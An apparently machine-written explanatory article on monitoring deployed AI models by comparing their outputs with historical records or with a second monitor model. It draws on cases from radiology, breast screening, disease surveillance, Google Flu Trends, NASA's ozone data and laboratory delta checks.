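# Checking a model's outputs against historical data or a second model trained to flag unexpected behaviour

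## What the two checks do and what a flag means

Post-deployment monitoring means checking an AI model's outputs once people have started to rely on them. The right answer to compare an output with often comes late and sometimes never comes, but two kinds of check can be done without it. A record check compares new outputs with past outputs, outcomes or measurements. In a monitor check, a second model or a simple rule examines the same case and flags outputs that look wrong. Neither check can establish that an output is wrong, because neither compares it with the right answer.

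### The vocabulary, from a model that reads head scans

A hospital might use a model that examines CT scans of the head and marks those that show bleeding inside the skull. This is the *primary model*, the one whose outputs someone wants to check. The *true outcome* is whether the patient was in fact bleeding. The *historical record* consists of the hospital's past scans, the model's past outputs, and the diagnoses that followed. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a review by Rohren and colleagues in which one commercial detector of this kind marked 13,569 of 332,809 scans (4%) as positive. Even that single figure can serve as a limited historical record, because a hospital can compare next week's share of positive scans with it.

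The *monitor* is the second model, or the rule, that examines the primary model's inputs, outputs or actions. A *flag* is a signal from either check that an output or a run of outputs is unexpected.

Suppose the detector reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The *base rate* of errors is then 5%. If a check flags 30 of those 50, its *detection rate* is 60%. (Statisticians also call this recall, but in breast screening that word means calling a woman back for more tests.) If the check also flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs, its *false-alarm rate* is 10%. Staff then have 125 flags to review, 95 of them on correct outputs. The 20 wrong outputs that weren't flagged are *joint misses*, because both the detector and the check failed on them.

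Two more terms describe sources of error. A *distribution shift* is a change in the kind or mix of inputs between training and use, as when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts taking in accident victims. A *blind spot* is a kind of input that a model systematically gets wrong without any sign of error, perhaps a very thin bleed that was rare in its training data.

### Why nobody can wait for the true outcome

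Women in the UK attend breast screening every three years, and a cancer missed at one screening may surface at any point before the next. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) therefore needed 39 months of follow-up on 115,973 women to evaluate Google's mammography model in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A clinic that waited that long to evaluate a model would run it unchecked for more than three years.

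Many radiology departments use a quicker method and compare the model's output with the radiologist's final report. Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, object that this comparison comes after the fact, and that a radiologist who has seen the model's answer may adjust the report to match, so the report is no longer an independent test of the model. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, point out that when software writes the labels, the same change in patients that disrupts the primary model can also disrupt the labelling software. If a model alone signs off "normal" chest X-rays, there is no radiologist's report to compare with, and hospitals lose their usual audit of discrepancies between readers. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*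 proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection instead.

Kelly and colleagues also show that a check can lead to a correction before any long-term cancer outcomes are known. They ran the mammography model silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with a recall threshold set on 2016 data. After about two weeks, the model would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Both of the model's rates were above the target, so the team made the threshold stricter, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They warn that the rates varied a lot from week to week, which makes a slower change hard to see.

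### One output, a run of outputs, a second opinion

That call-back rate is a record check on a stream of outputs, but a record check can also examine one output at a time. If the head-scan detector measures a bleed and returns a volume larger than any in the hospital's archive, that number alone is enough for a flag. A rise in the share of positive scans from 4% to 9% in a week is visible only across the whole run of outputs, because a single positive scan is ordinary.

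Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, make the same division for industrial systems and argue that the run deserves special attention. Engineers usually design such systems so that one wrong output cannot cause a disaster by itself, but a model that keeps failing may still be failing when another fault occurs. The argument applies poorly to medicine, where missing a single bleed may be disastrous by itself.

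A monitor may solve the same task as the primary model and flag any case where their answers differ, it may only estimate how suspicious the output looks, or it may be a plain rule. Kaakai and Raffi's example is a model that judges photographs of welds at the carmaker Renault, with rules that flag photographs too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model to handle. On 11,000 test images, the rules caught between 90% and 100% of the seriously degraded ones, and between 21% and 32% of their alarms were for images with little or nothing wrong. These figures don't show how many misjudged welds the rules would have caught, because a model can judge a blurred photograph correctly and a sharp one wrongly.

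Checking outputs against historical data assumes that the past is a fair guide to the present. When a second model does the checking, it has to fail on different cases from the primary model, or it will miss the same errors.

### A flag marks a departure, not an error

An output can be expected or unexpected, and in either case it can be right or wrong. The breast-screening study by Kelly and colleagues contains all four combinations, if we treat the human readers' final decision as the monitor.

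| Output of the primary model | Example | What the check achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and right | Model and readers both clear a woman, and no cancer appears in 39 months | No flag, and no need for one |
| Expected and wrong | Model and readers both clear her, and a cancer appears before her next screening | A joint miss |
| Unexpected and right | Readers clear her, the model marks her scan, and a cancer appears later | A false alarm |
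| Unexpected and wrong | Readers clear her, the model marks her scan, and no cancer appears | A caught error |

The "unexpected and right" outputs are a problem for a check based on agreement with the readers. Of the cancers that surfaced between screenings, the model had marked 25.0% on the earlier scan. A clinic would buy the model for these detections, but the check counts every one of them as suspect, and a rule that let the readers overrule the model at each flag would have discarded them. The other 75% are joint misses by the table's definition, though some of those tumours may not yet have been visible to any reader. Not all of the early detections were fully right, since the model pointed to the correct breast in 88.0% of them and to the precise spot in only 58.1%.

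A stream of data can also depart from the record without the model making more errors. Kore and colleagues ran a drift detector, which checked both images and outputs against past data, over 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group. It flagged the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay. The primary model's AUROC, a measure of how reliably it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, hardly changed, so the outputs had become unexpected but were on average about as good as before. The score pooled 14 conditions, however, and could have missed changes in individual ones. In the team's other experiments, scores for individual conditions changed when the pooled score did not.

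Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, deliberately constructed the extreme case. They took two chest X-ray classifiers and altered the internal numbers that each computes on the way to its answer, choosing changes that the last step of the calculation cancels out. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. The six alarms correctly detected a change, but that change had no effect on the answers. Both classifiers had fallen short of the quality bar that the team set beforehand, but the result was the same on two further models that passed theirs.

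When the team shifted the outputs of those two further models directly, the output monitor caught all four of the larger shifts and the internal monitor caught nothing. This does not show that checking outputs is better overall, because a check can flag only changes that affect what it measures.

### Both checks side by side: a radiology system from 2023

An early design that combines the two checks appeared in November 2023. Venugopal and colleagues, all at the company CARPL.ai in New Delhi, ran three commercial models on 3,993 chest X-rays from one imaging clinic. Each model checked for consolidation, a patch of lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air. One was the primary model, and the other two monitored it.

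Their monitor check, *predictive divergence*, compares the distribution of the primary model's scores over a period with the distribution of each monitor's scores on the same scans. Their record check, *temporal stability*, compares the distribution of the primary model's scores with that of its own earlier scores. The design calls for comparison with a moving average of past months, but the team had so little data that they compared each month with the one before. Both measures use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions, measures how far each is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. It is zero when the distributions are identical and larger the more they differ.

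| Period | Scans | Primary model against monitor A | Primary model against monitor B | Primary model against its previous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2019 | 969 | 0.116 | 0.547 | – |
| Feb 2020 | 489 | 0.094 | 0.533 | 0.056 |
| Mar 2020 | 646 | 0.124 | 0.514 | 0.051 |
| Apr 2020 | 543 | 0.143 | 0.538 | 0.051 |
| May 2020 | 352 | 0.112 | 0.515 | 0.105 |
| June 2020 | 994 | 0.272 | 0.173 | 0.435 |

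The first COVID-19 wave began at the clinic in June 2020. The record check showed a sharp change for all three models, with the two monitors' own scores moving by 0.505 and 0.465. The monitor check gave contradictory results. The primary model went outside the team's 20% tolerance against monitor A, but came inside it for the first time against monitor B, after being far outside it from the beginning. A clinic using only monitor B would therefore have had an alarm in every quiet month before the wave and none when it began.

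The paper's explanation is plausible. Monitor B had probably been marking too many scans as positive, and once many patients did have consolidation, the other models' scores rose towards Monitor B's. Agreement therefore increased although no model had improved, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that a smaller divergence implies a more accurate primary model.

Another limit of the measure is that it compares whole distributions, not individual patients. Two models that each mark 40 scans in 1,000 with the same scores would show no divergence, even if they marked a different 40 patients.

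The study used no true outcomes, so it cannot sort June's flags into the rows of the earlier table. A perfectly accurate model would also have changed its outputs when the patients changed. The tolerance is also unclear, because the study describes the 0.105 in May as crossing it, which does not fit a limit of 20%. May also had the fewest scans, and with few scans, chance alone pushes two distributions apart. The study does establish that a clinic can compute both signals from outputs it already has, if it also pays the fee for two extra models on every scan.

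Later systems follow the same general plan. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested one such system on archived X-rays at two NHS trusts. It checks the images for outliers, compares the primary model's outputs with a baseline adjusted for age and sex, and tracks how often human readers accept the model's answers. Acceptance stayed level at one trust and rose over ten sessions at the other. Luis and colleagues suspect that readers were increasingly deferring to the model, but acceptance could also have risen because readers were learning when to trust it.

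### What practitioners say is missing

Little has been published about running such checks in practice. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, but when it stepped up its monitoring, Cook, Klug and colleagues (*State of the AI*, 2026) found few practical reports to learn from. The broadest survey of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), from the US standards institute NIST. For this survey, Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers.

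They sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Record checks and monitor checks belong mostly to functionality, which covers whether a system still works as intended. In this category, the practitioners seemed fairly sure what they wanted to monitor but much less sure how to do it. They reported that they lacked good reference answers to test outputs against and had trouble telling when a model had become outdated. They asked how to combine human labelling with a model that acts as judge, and whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. One attendee called recording uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

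This is evidence about opinion, since Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what attendees said and did not measure how often any check fails. They were also mainly interested in generative AI, not scan readers. Still, the complaints closely match the weak points of the 2023 radiology system. Attendees wanted agreed limits on how far a system may deviate before someone steps in, and they were unclear about the plan once a check had found an anomaly. Some asked whether anybody had established a performance baseline.

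## Choosing the historical record, and how a bad one misleads

A performance baseline is a selection from past data, and that selection largely determines what a check against the record can catch. Some of the best measurements of this effect come from disease surveillance, where health agencies compare each day's count of patients with earlier counts. The same arithmetic also applies to model outputs, such as the number of scans a hospital's detector marks positive.

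### Past outputs or past true outcomes

Past outputs are plentiful and easy to collect, but they include the model's old errors. If the head-scan detector has missed thin bleeds since its first day, those misses are part of the baseline.

Staff can measure a model's errors directly against true outcomes from past cases, but these outcomes arrive late and often cover only some cases. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it lends the money, so its record has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused. One compromise is to extract probable outcomes from other documents. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and software compares them with the imaging model's predictions. Staff inspect the disagreements and add the confirmed outcomes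 to the monitoring data. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so a hospital still needs a smaller set of outcomes that people have confirmed.

### A fixed or a rolling window

A fixed window is a past period that someone has examined and approved, such as the detector's first three months. Because the window never moves, a slow decline measured against it eventually grows large enough to see. But a fixed window goes out of date for the same reasons a prediction model does. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data all change.

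A rolling window contains the most recent week, month or year of data, so it follows gradual changes in the patients without anyone adjusting it. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses one for a loan model with a training cutoff at the end of 2009. For each year from 2010 to 2018, it compares new loans only with those from roughly the previous three years. This shows whether the new loans differ from recent ones. If nobody has retrained the model, it is also useful to check whether new loans still resemble the ones it was trained on, which requires a fixed record.

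A rolling window usually needs a gap between its last day and the present. Without one, the start of a problem enters the record and shifts what counts as normal. The right length depends on the kind of change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a gap of 200 data points in a system that estimates how accurate a model was before a change. After an abrupt change, the estimate was off by 0.003, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. With gradual change, the gap raised the error from 0.004 to 0.037 because the system was discarding good recent data. The error reached 0.313 on a stream where old conditions kept coming back, because the window then included data from an earlier set of conditions.

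### How far back to go

A common method in disease surveillance compares today's count with the average of seven recent days, skipping the two days just before today, and measures the difference in standard deviations. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, measured how much a longer window would help. They added artificial cases to real counts from US military clinics and hospital emergency departments, then calculated the share of days on which each version of the method would have detected them. Every version gave alerts on 1% of days, so none could do better just by alerting more often.

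In the versions that adjusted for total visits and set a minimum standard deviation, lengthening the window from 7 to 28 days raised the share from 70.8% to 79.4% in the clinics and from 53.6% to 64.8% in the emergency departments. Seven days are too few for a steady estimate of how much counts ordinarily vary. The longer window improved that estimate, though it did not predict the daily count any better.

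*Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports that a New York City team kept a seven-day window because a longer one hardly changed the distance between expected and actual counts. This is consistent with the results of Tokars and colleagues, who also found no change in that distance. They found that the longer window improved detection, but the New York team did not base its choice on detection.

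*Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against adding more years of data when the way of collecting it has changed, and suggests using more of the recent weeks with a term for the season. The UK Health Security Agency's system does this with five years of weekly counts. Old outbreaks in those counts would raise the level that counts as normal, so the system reduces the weight of any past week that is far from its expected count, as *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* explains. A week with a standardised distance of 4 gets one-sixteenth of the usual weight.

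*Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a stricter approach, which automatically corrects suspected outbreaks before they enter the baseline. Both methods suit temporary problems. After a permanent change, such a filter may keep removing data that are now normal, and the alarms continue until someone starts a new record.

### Separate records by season, site and subgroup

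The military clinics received between 16% and 21% of their weekly visits on each weekday, but only 3% or 4% on each weekend day, so an ordinary Monday's count looks alarmingly high compared with a Sunday's. When Tokars and colleagues used separate 28-day records for weekdays and weekends, the share of added cases they caught in raw counts rose from 62.0% to 77.0%. Once they had adjusted for total visits, the share rose only from 79.4% to 82.0%, presumably because the adjustment had already removed most of the weekly pattern. In the emergency departments, which were about equally busy all week, using separate records lowered the share from 64.8% to 62.1%. Separate records must include older days to have enough data, and older days are a slightly worse guide.

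Splitting the record by site or patient group also matters, because a change in the mix of scans can raise a false flag or hide a real decline. Suppose the head-scan detector marks 10% of emergency scans and 2% of outpatient scans as positive, and a quarter of all scans come from the emergency department. The overall share of positives is 4%. If emergency scans grow to half of the total, the overall share rises to 6%, and the check may raise a flag although the detector works as before. If the detector also begins to miss bleeds and marks only 6% of emergency scans as positive, the overall share returns to 4%. Only a separate emergency record would reveal the decline. However, every split leaves fewer cases in each record, and a rural site with ten scans a week has too few for its own.

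### Model versions and write access

A new version of the primary model may produce different outputs on the same scans, so the old version's outputs are a poor reference for it. The hospital can run the new version on archived scans and store the outputs as a new record. This requires storing the model version, date and site with each output.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers clinical systems in which a second AI model judges the first, and an update to either model can change the results. Staff can re-score a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases to see whether the judge's behaviour on them has changed. They also need clinicians to review new cases, because the fixed set cannot show whether the judge is reliable on today's patients.

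The remaining choice is who may write to the record. The team that maintains the primary model has good reasons to correct past data, but its corrections can delete the strange values that a later investigator needs. It is safer to keep the raw values, store corrections separately, and let no single team overwrite both.

### When the model and the check share a record: the ozone hole

Many primary models learn from the same archive that later serves as their historical record. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients had a bleed and radiologists missed the ten thinnest, leaving 40 positive cases in the archive. A detector trained on it may miss the thinnest bleeds too and mark 4% of new scans, which matches the record. Comparison with that archive can't reveal the error, so someone has to re-read a sample of scans without seeing the old reports. Even with correct labels, training data make the baseline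 too favourable, because models usually do better on cases they were trained on. The reference should come from a later period.

NASA's satellite measurement of ozone in the early 1980s is a famous case of a shared record. The people who processed the data tell the story differently from the popular version, in which NASA's software threw away very low readings over Antarctica and the agency discovered the ozone hole in its own data only after British scientists had published theirs in May 1985.

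The satellite measured ultraviolet light, and software converted the measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. According to Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, the total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU), the usual measure of how much ozone lies overhead. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. The ozone estimates and the flags therefore depended on the same past measurements. McPeters gave the exact limit, 180 DU, in a letter that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. McPeters insisted in the letter that the software flagged questionable data and never simply discarded them.

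Processing ran about nine months late, so the NASA team didn't reach the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. The team noticed a sudden rise in flags, ruled out a fault in the satellite, and turned to the only ground measurements it could get, from the South Pole. The station there had reported about 300 DU, a normal value, but this was wrong because the station had used the wrong wavelengths. Its scientists later withdrew the data. The British station's readings, which would have settled the matter, were not in the international archive. When the next season's South Pole data agreed with the satellite, the team submitted a conference abstract in December 1984, five months before the British paper.

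Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own work, but their account has some support. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Gavin Schmidt, who also works at NASA, provides the submitted abstract and calls the popular story mostly true, except that people at NASA had noticed. Joseph Farman, who led the British study, was much harsher in an oral history that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article. He recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data while nobody was looking at it. Farman had no first-hand knowledge of NASA's processing, though he agreed that NASA had kept the values.

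According to the participants, the flag worked. But the team needed a second source to interpret it, and the one it had gave wrong values that agreed with past experience. A second ground station would have helped more than a better limit. NASA also had to extend its profiles below 200 DU before the software could turn the flagged readings into usable ozone values.

### Slow decline inside a rolling window

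A rolling window can hide a gradual decline because each slightly worse week becomes part of the reference for the next. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, uses two windows to address this. Every four hours it compares the newest average quality score with the average for the past 7 days, and a drop of 1.5 points triggers a warning. It also compares the 7-day average with a 30-day average, and a difference of 1 point triggers a warning.

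Suppose quality falls by 0.1 points a day. The newest score is then only about 0.35 points below the 7-day average, so the short comparison gives no warning. The long comparison does give one, because the 7-day average is about 1.15 points below the 30-day average. If quality falls half as fast, the long comparison shows a difference of only about 0.6 points, and neither comparison gives a warning. After 60 days at that rate, the score has fallen by 3 points, which is more than the 2.5-point drop that *MOSS* treats as critical when it happens at once.

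A longer rolling window catches slower declines, but it still misses any that are slow enough. A fixed reference from a period of known quality doesn't have this limit, so it makes sense to keep one alongside the rolling window and compare the two every month or so. If the distance from the fixed reference keeps growing while the rolling check flags nothing, that suggests the rolling check is missing a slow decline.

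### Stale records: Google Flu Trends and the French lockdown

Google Flu Trends estimated flu-like illness in the United States from Google searches. Its developers picked, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose official figures came out about two weeks late. With so many terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match by chance. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised the model that year.

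*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examined the revised version of Google's flu model. Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, the model overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season, and in early 2013 it put the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness at more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232.

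Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine were largely responsible for the overestimates. Google began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The evidence is circumstantial, partly because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model. The errors were easy to find, because they went in the same direction for most of two years and one week's error helped to predict the next. Anyone who had regularly compared the estimates with the CDC's later figures could have corrected much of the excess.

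The COVID-19 pandemic made past data a poor reference within days. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied the kind of model the electricity company EDF uses to forecast national demand. They fitted it to data from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested several ways of adapting it. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

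| Forecasting method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April 2020 | 16 April – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Original model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Model corrected with Italian lockdown data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Model allowed to change sharply at the lockdown and then updated with new French data | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |

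The original model kept forecasting too much demand, even though its inputs included demand from the day before and the week before. Its forecasts would have looked more normal than actual demand, so checking them against forecasts from earlier springs could have missed much of the problem. Comparing them with actual demand, which grid operators know almost immediately, would have revealed it within a day or two.

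It was harder to find a better record than to notice that the old one had failed. Weekday demand had come to look like Saturday demand, yet treating every day as a Saturday gave forecasts that were too low and worse than the original model's. Data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, were very useful at first. On the first two days, the model with the Italian correction had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the original. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the Italian data were making the forecasts worse. Obst and colleagues got their best results from new French data, once they had a few weeks' worth.

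### When predictions change the outcomes

A medical prediction is supposed to change what happens next, whereas a demand forecast doesn't normally change how much electricity people use that evening. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses constructed examples, not measured ones, to describe two ways that acting on medical predictions distorts the record.

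In one example, doctors offer a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get the machine and dies, and the death goes into the record as a correct prediction. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. Nothing looks wrong in the accuracy figures. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses when a model can keep ranking patients well while its use harms them.

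The other distortion makes a useful model look bad. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients are at risk of dangerously low blood pressure, and 40 of them would develop it without treatment. If doctors prevent 30 of those cases, the record contains only 10, and the other 90 warnings look like false alarms. Recalibrating the model on this record will make it underestimate the danger.

The obvious precaution is to record what the doctors did alongside each prediction and outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues add that high compliance with a model's advice combined with apparently poor accuracy can be a sign that the model is working. But treatment records alone don't show what would have happened if the doctors had acted differently. A trial that randomly assigns the model to some hospital units can measure its effect, though trials are slow and expensive, and withholding a useful warning may be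 unethical. Models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment avoid part of the problem but require strong assumptions when the data don't come from a trial. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) sets aside a batch of cases to test only whether predictions are influencing outcomes. Staff can repeat the test at intervals, since the answer may change.

### A record that someone has altered

Lazer and colleagues distinguish changes a company makes to its own service from deliberate manipulation by the people being observed. They saw no sign of manipulation in Google Flu Trends, but they note that campaigns and companies try to make their candidate or product trend on Twitter because they know journalists are watching.

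Attackers can exploit a historical record in a similar way. Someone planning a large fraudulent transfer can first send a series of steadily larger legitimate ones, until a large amount looks ordinary for that account. An insider with write access can do this faster by editing the old amounts. In both cases the check doesn't flag the bad output, so the record itself needs checking. Comparing it with an earlier copy reveals edits, while gradual manipulation appears as steady movement away from a fixed reference.

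To protect the historical record against edits, an organisation can keep a copy that the staff running the model cannot change. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each day's data, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. Neither measure helps with data that were false on arrival. A perfectly protected archive would still have preserved the false 300 DU reported by the South Pole station. To catch such errors, someone has to compare a sample of new entries with an independent source before they become part of the baseline.

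## Testing a single output against the record

Hospital laboratories have much the same problem as people running AI models. Their machines produce thousands of results a day, doctors act on them within hours, and nobody has the true values to compare them with. Laboratories have tested single results against earlier ones since the 1970s, so much of the evidence on such tests comes from them. In the laboratory examples, the machine's reading corresponds to the primary model's output.

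### Fixed plausibility limits

The simplest test sets a lowest and a highest believable value and flags anything outside that range. If the head-scan detector reports a bleed with a negative volume, or one larger than the skull, the number is wrong. Most limits are less clear-cut. The laboratory in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* holds back any prothrombin time (a measure of how fast blood clots) of 9 seconds or less, or 70 seconds or more. A specialist repeats the test, and the result goes on a list for an immediate phone call to the doctors, because a value that extreme may mean an emergency.

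Fixed limits catch misplaced decimal points, wrong units and broken sensors. They miss any error that stays inside the range, which has to be wide enough to include results from very sick patients. If a patient's blood takes 40 seconds to clot and the machine reports 12, the result passes. Fixed limits also flag true values that nobody expected, as NASA's limit of 180 Dobson units did with ozone readings over Antarctica.

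A related kind of rule compares several outputs for the same case. If a detector reports both "no bleed" and a bleed of 20 ml, the outputs contradict each other, even though each is plausible alone. Laboratories combine many such rules. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a system at Zhongshan Hospital that had 359 rules for 60 tests and released a report without human review only if the report broke none of them. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the specialist who receives a held result also sees which rule it broke, which makes the flag easier to investigate.

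### Comparing with the same subject's earlier value

A delta check compares a patient's new result with their previous one and flags a large change. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* traces the idea to a 1974 proposal by Nosanchuk and Gottman, who wanted to find blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. The limits can be much narrower when there is an earlier result to compare against. A potassium level of 5.2 mmol/L is common in a hospital, but it is a 30% rise for someone who had 4.0 the day before.

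The limit has to allow for two sources of ordinary variation. A machine gives slightly different readings of the same sample (analytical variation), and a healthy person's blood changes a little from day to day (within-person variation). Both figures are standard deviations, expressed as a percentage of the average value. The *reference change value* combines them:

reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(analytical variation² + within-person variation²)

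The last square root gives the standard deviation of a single result. The standard deviation of the difference between two results is √2 times as large. If the differences follow a bell curve, 95% of them are within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. With an analytical variation of 3% and a within-person variation of 5%, the standard deviation is √(9 + 25) = 5.8% for one result and 8.2% for a difference, so the limit is 1.96 × 8.2%, or about 16%. The check passes a change from 100 to 115 and flags a change from 100 to 117. It will also flag about one stable patient in 20.

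*Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* takes the analytical figure from a laboratory's routine quality-control measurements and the within-person figure from a European database. A laboratory that wants fewer false alarms can replace 1.96 with a larger number. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses 2.58 for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, which should keep false alarms to 1% and gives a limit of 19%. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* notes that the formula assumes everybody has the same within-person variation, and describes a logarithmic version, with different limits for rises and falls, as the currently recommended method.

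Hospital patients are often unstable, so their results change more than the formula allows. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, used the changes recorded among inpatients at a Barcelona hospital in 2018. For each substance, they set the limits so that 5% of changes fell below the lower one and 5% above the upper one. They then applied the limits to 43 reports that the laboratory knew to be wrong. Of these, 31 came from samples contaminated with fluid from an intravenous drip and 12 from mislabelled samples. Not every report included every test.

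| Substance | Allowed change | Contaminated samples caught | Mislabelled samples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | −19% to +22% | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Creatinine | −25% to +40% | 15 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| Glucose | −37% to +68% | 21 of 31 | 3 of 12 |
| Sodium | −4% to +4% | 17 of 31 | 5 of 12 |

With the limits for all the substances applied together, each of the 43 reports had at least one flag. This probably overstates the detection rate, because the test included only errors that the laboratory's existing checks had already found. Combining limits also produces more flags. Each limit flags 10% of changes by design, so if five substances changed independently, 41% of reports would have at least one flag. The real share is probably lower, since substances in the blood tend to change together.

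*Delta check practices and outcomes* (2017), by Schifman, Talbert and Souers, is the largest study of what causes these alerts. Staff at 49 laboratories recorded what they found after 6,541 alerts, which came from 4,505 rounds of testing. They identified 234 testing problems, or about one for every 19 rounds. Only 12 of these were mislabelled samples, the error the check was originally meant to find. The most common problems were substances that interfered with the test (77), contamination (62) and clotted samples (51). In about a third of the rounds, staff attributed the change to the patient's physiology.

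The true share of errors could be higher than 5%, because staff didn't investigate some alerts. Ford (2015), who interviewed Schifman and Talbert about the study, reports that slightly more than 75% of the rounds led to any evaluation. Investigated alerts revealed a problem 14% of the time for potassium, but only 2.5% of the time for creatinine. A delta check flags a disagreement between two values, and in 23.8% of the problems the fault was in the previous sample, although staff checked the current sample 36 times as often. The study started from alerts, so it can't show how many errors passed without one.

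Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* advise using delta checks only for tests that doctors order often and whose results vary much less within one person than between people. If everyone has nearly the same level of a substance, comparing a result with the patient's earlier ones is unlikely to reveal that the blood came from someone else.

A delta check also misses any error that affects both values equally, such as when the head-scan detector fails to flag a thin bleed two days in a row.

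### Ranking a deviation among past deviations

The reference change value relies on a bell curve, which describes bleed growth poorly because most bleeds change little between two scans and a few grow enormously. A *conformal p-value* uses only the rank of a deviation, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

Staff first choose a measure of deviation that they can calculate without the true outcome, such as the change in bleed volume between a patient's two latest scans. They calculate it for n past cases and for the new one. Then:

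p = (1 + number of past deviations at least as large) / (n + 1)

Suppose the detector reports that a bleed has grown by 30 ml, and 4 of 999 past pairs of scans show a change at least that large. The p-value is (1 + 4) / (999 + 1), or 0.005. The 1 added to the top and bottom counts the new case. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top five is 5 in 1,000. The p-value is 0.005 whether the bleed really grew by 30 ml or the detector misread the scan.

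*ConfHit* (2026), which applies the method to generative design, states two conditions. The measure of deviation must not have been fitted to the past cases used for the ranking, and the old and new cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of what was observed. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable, but a distribution shift usually breaks this condition.

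In the Barcelona laboratory example, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro say that urgent samples generally need wider limits than scheduled ones. An urgent result ranked among scheduled results would therefore tend to get a p-value that is too small, and staff would see too many flags. It is more dangerous to rank a stable outpatient's result against a record full of intensive-care patients, because a change that should cause alarm may look ordinary.

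Even when the cases are exchangeable, testing many outputs can produce many false flags. A cutoff of 0.005 applied to 10,000 ordinary outputs flags about 50 of them. If the hospital also has 20 anomalous outputs and the test catches them all, about 50 of its 70 flags are still false.

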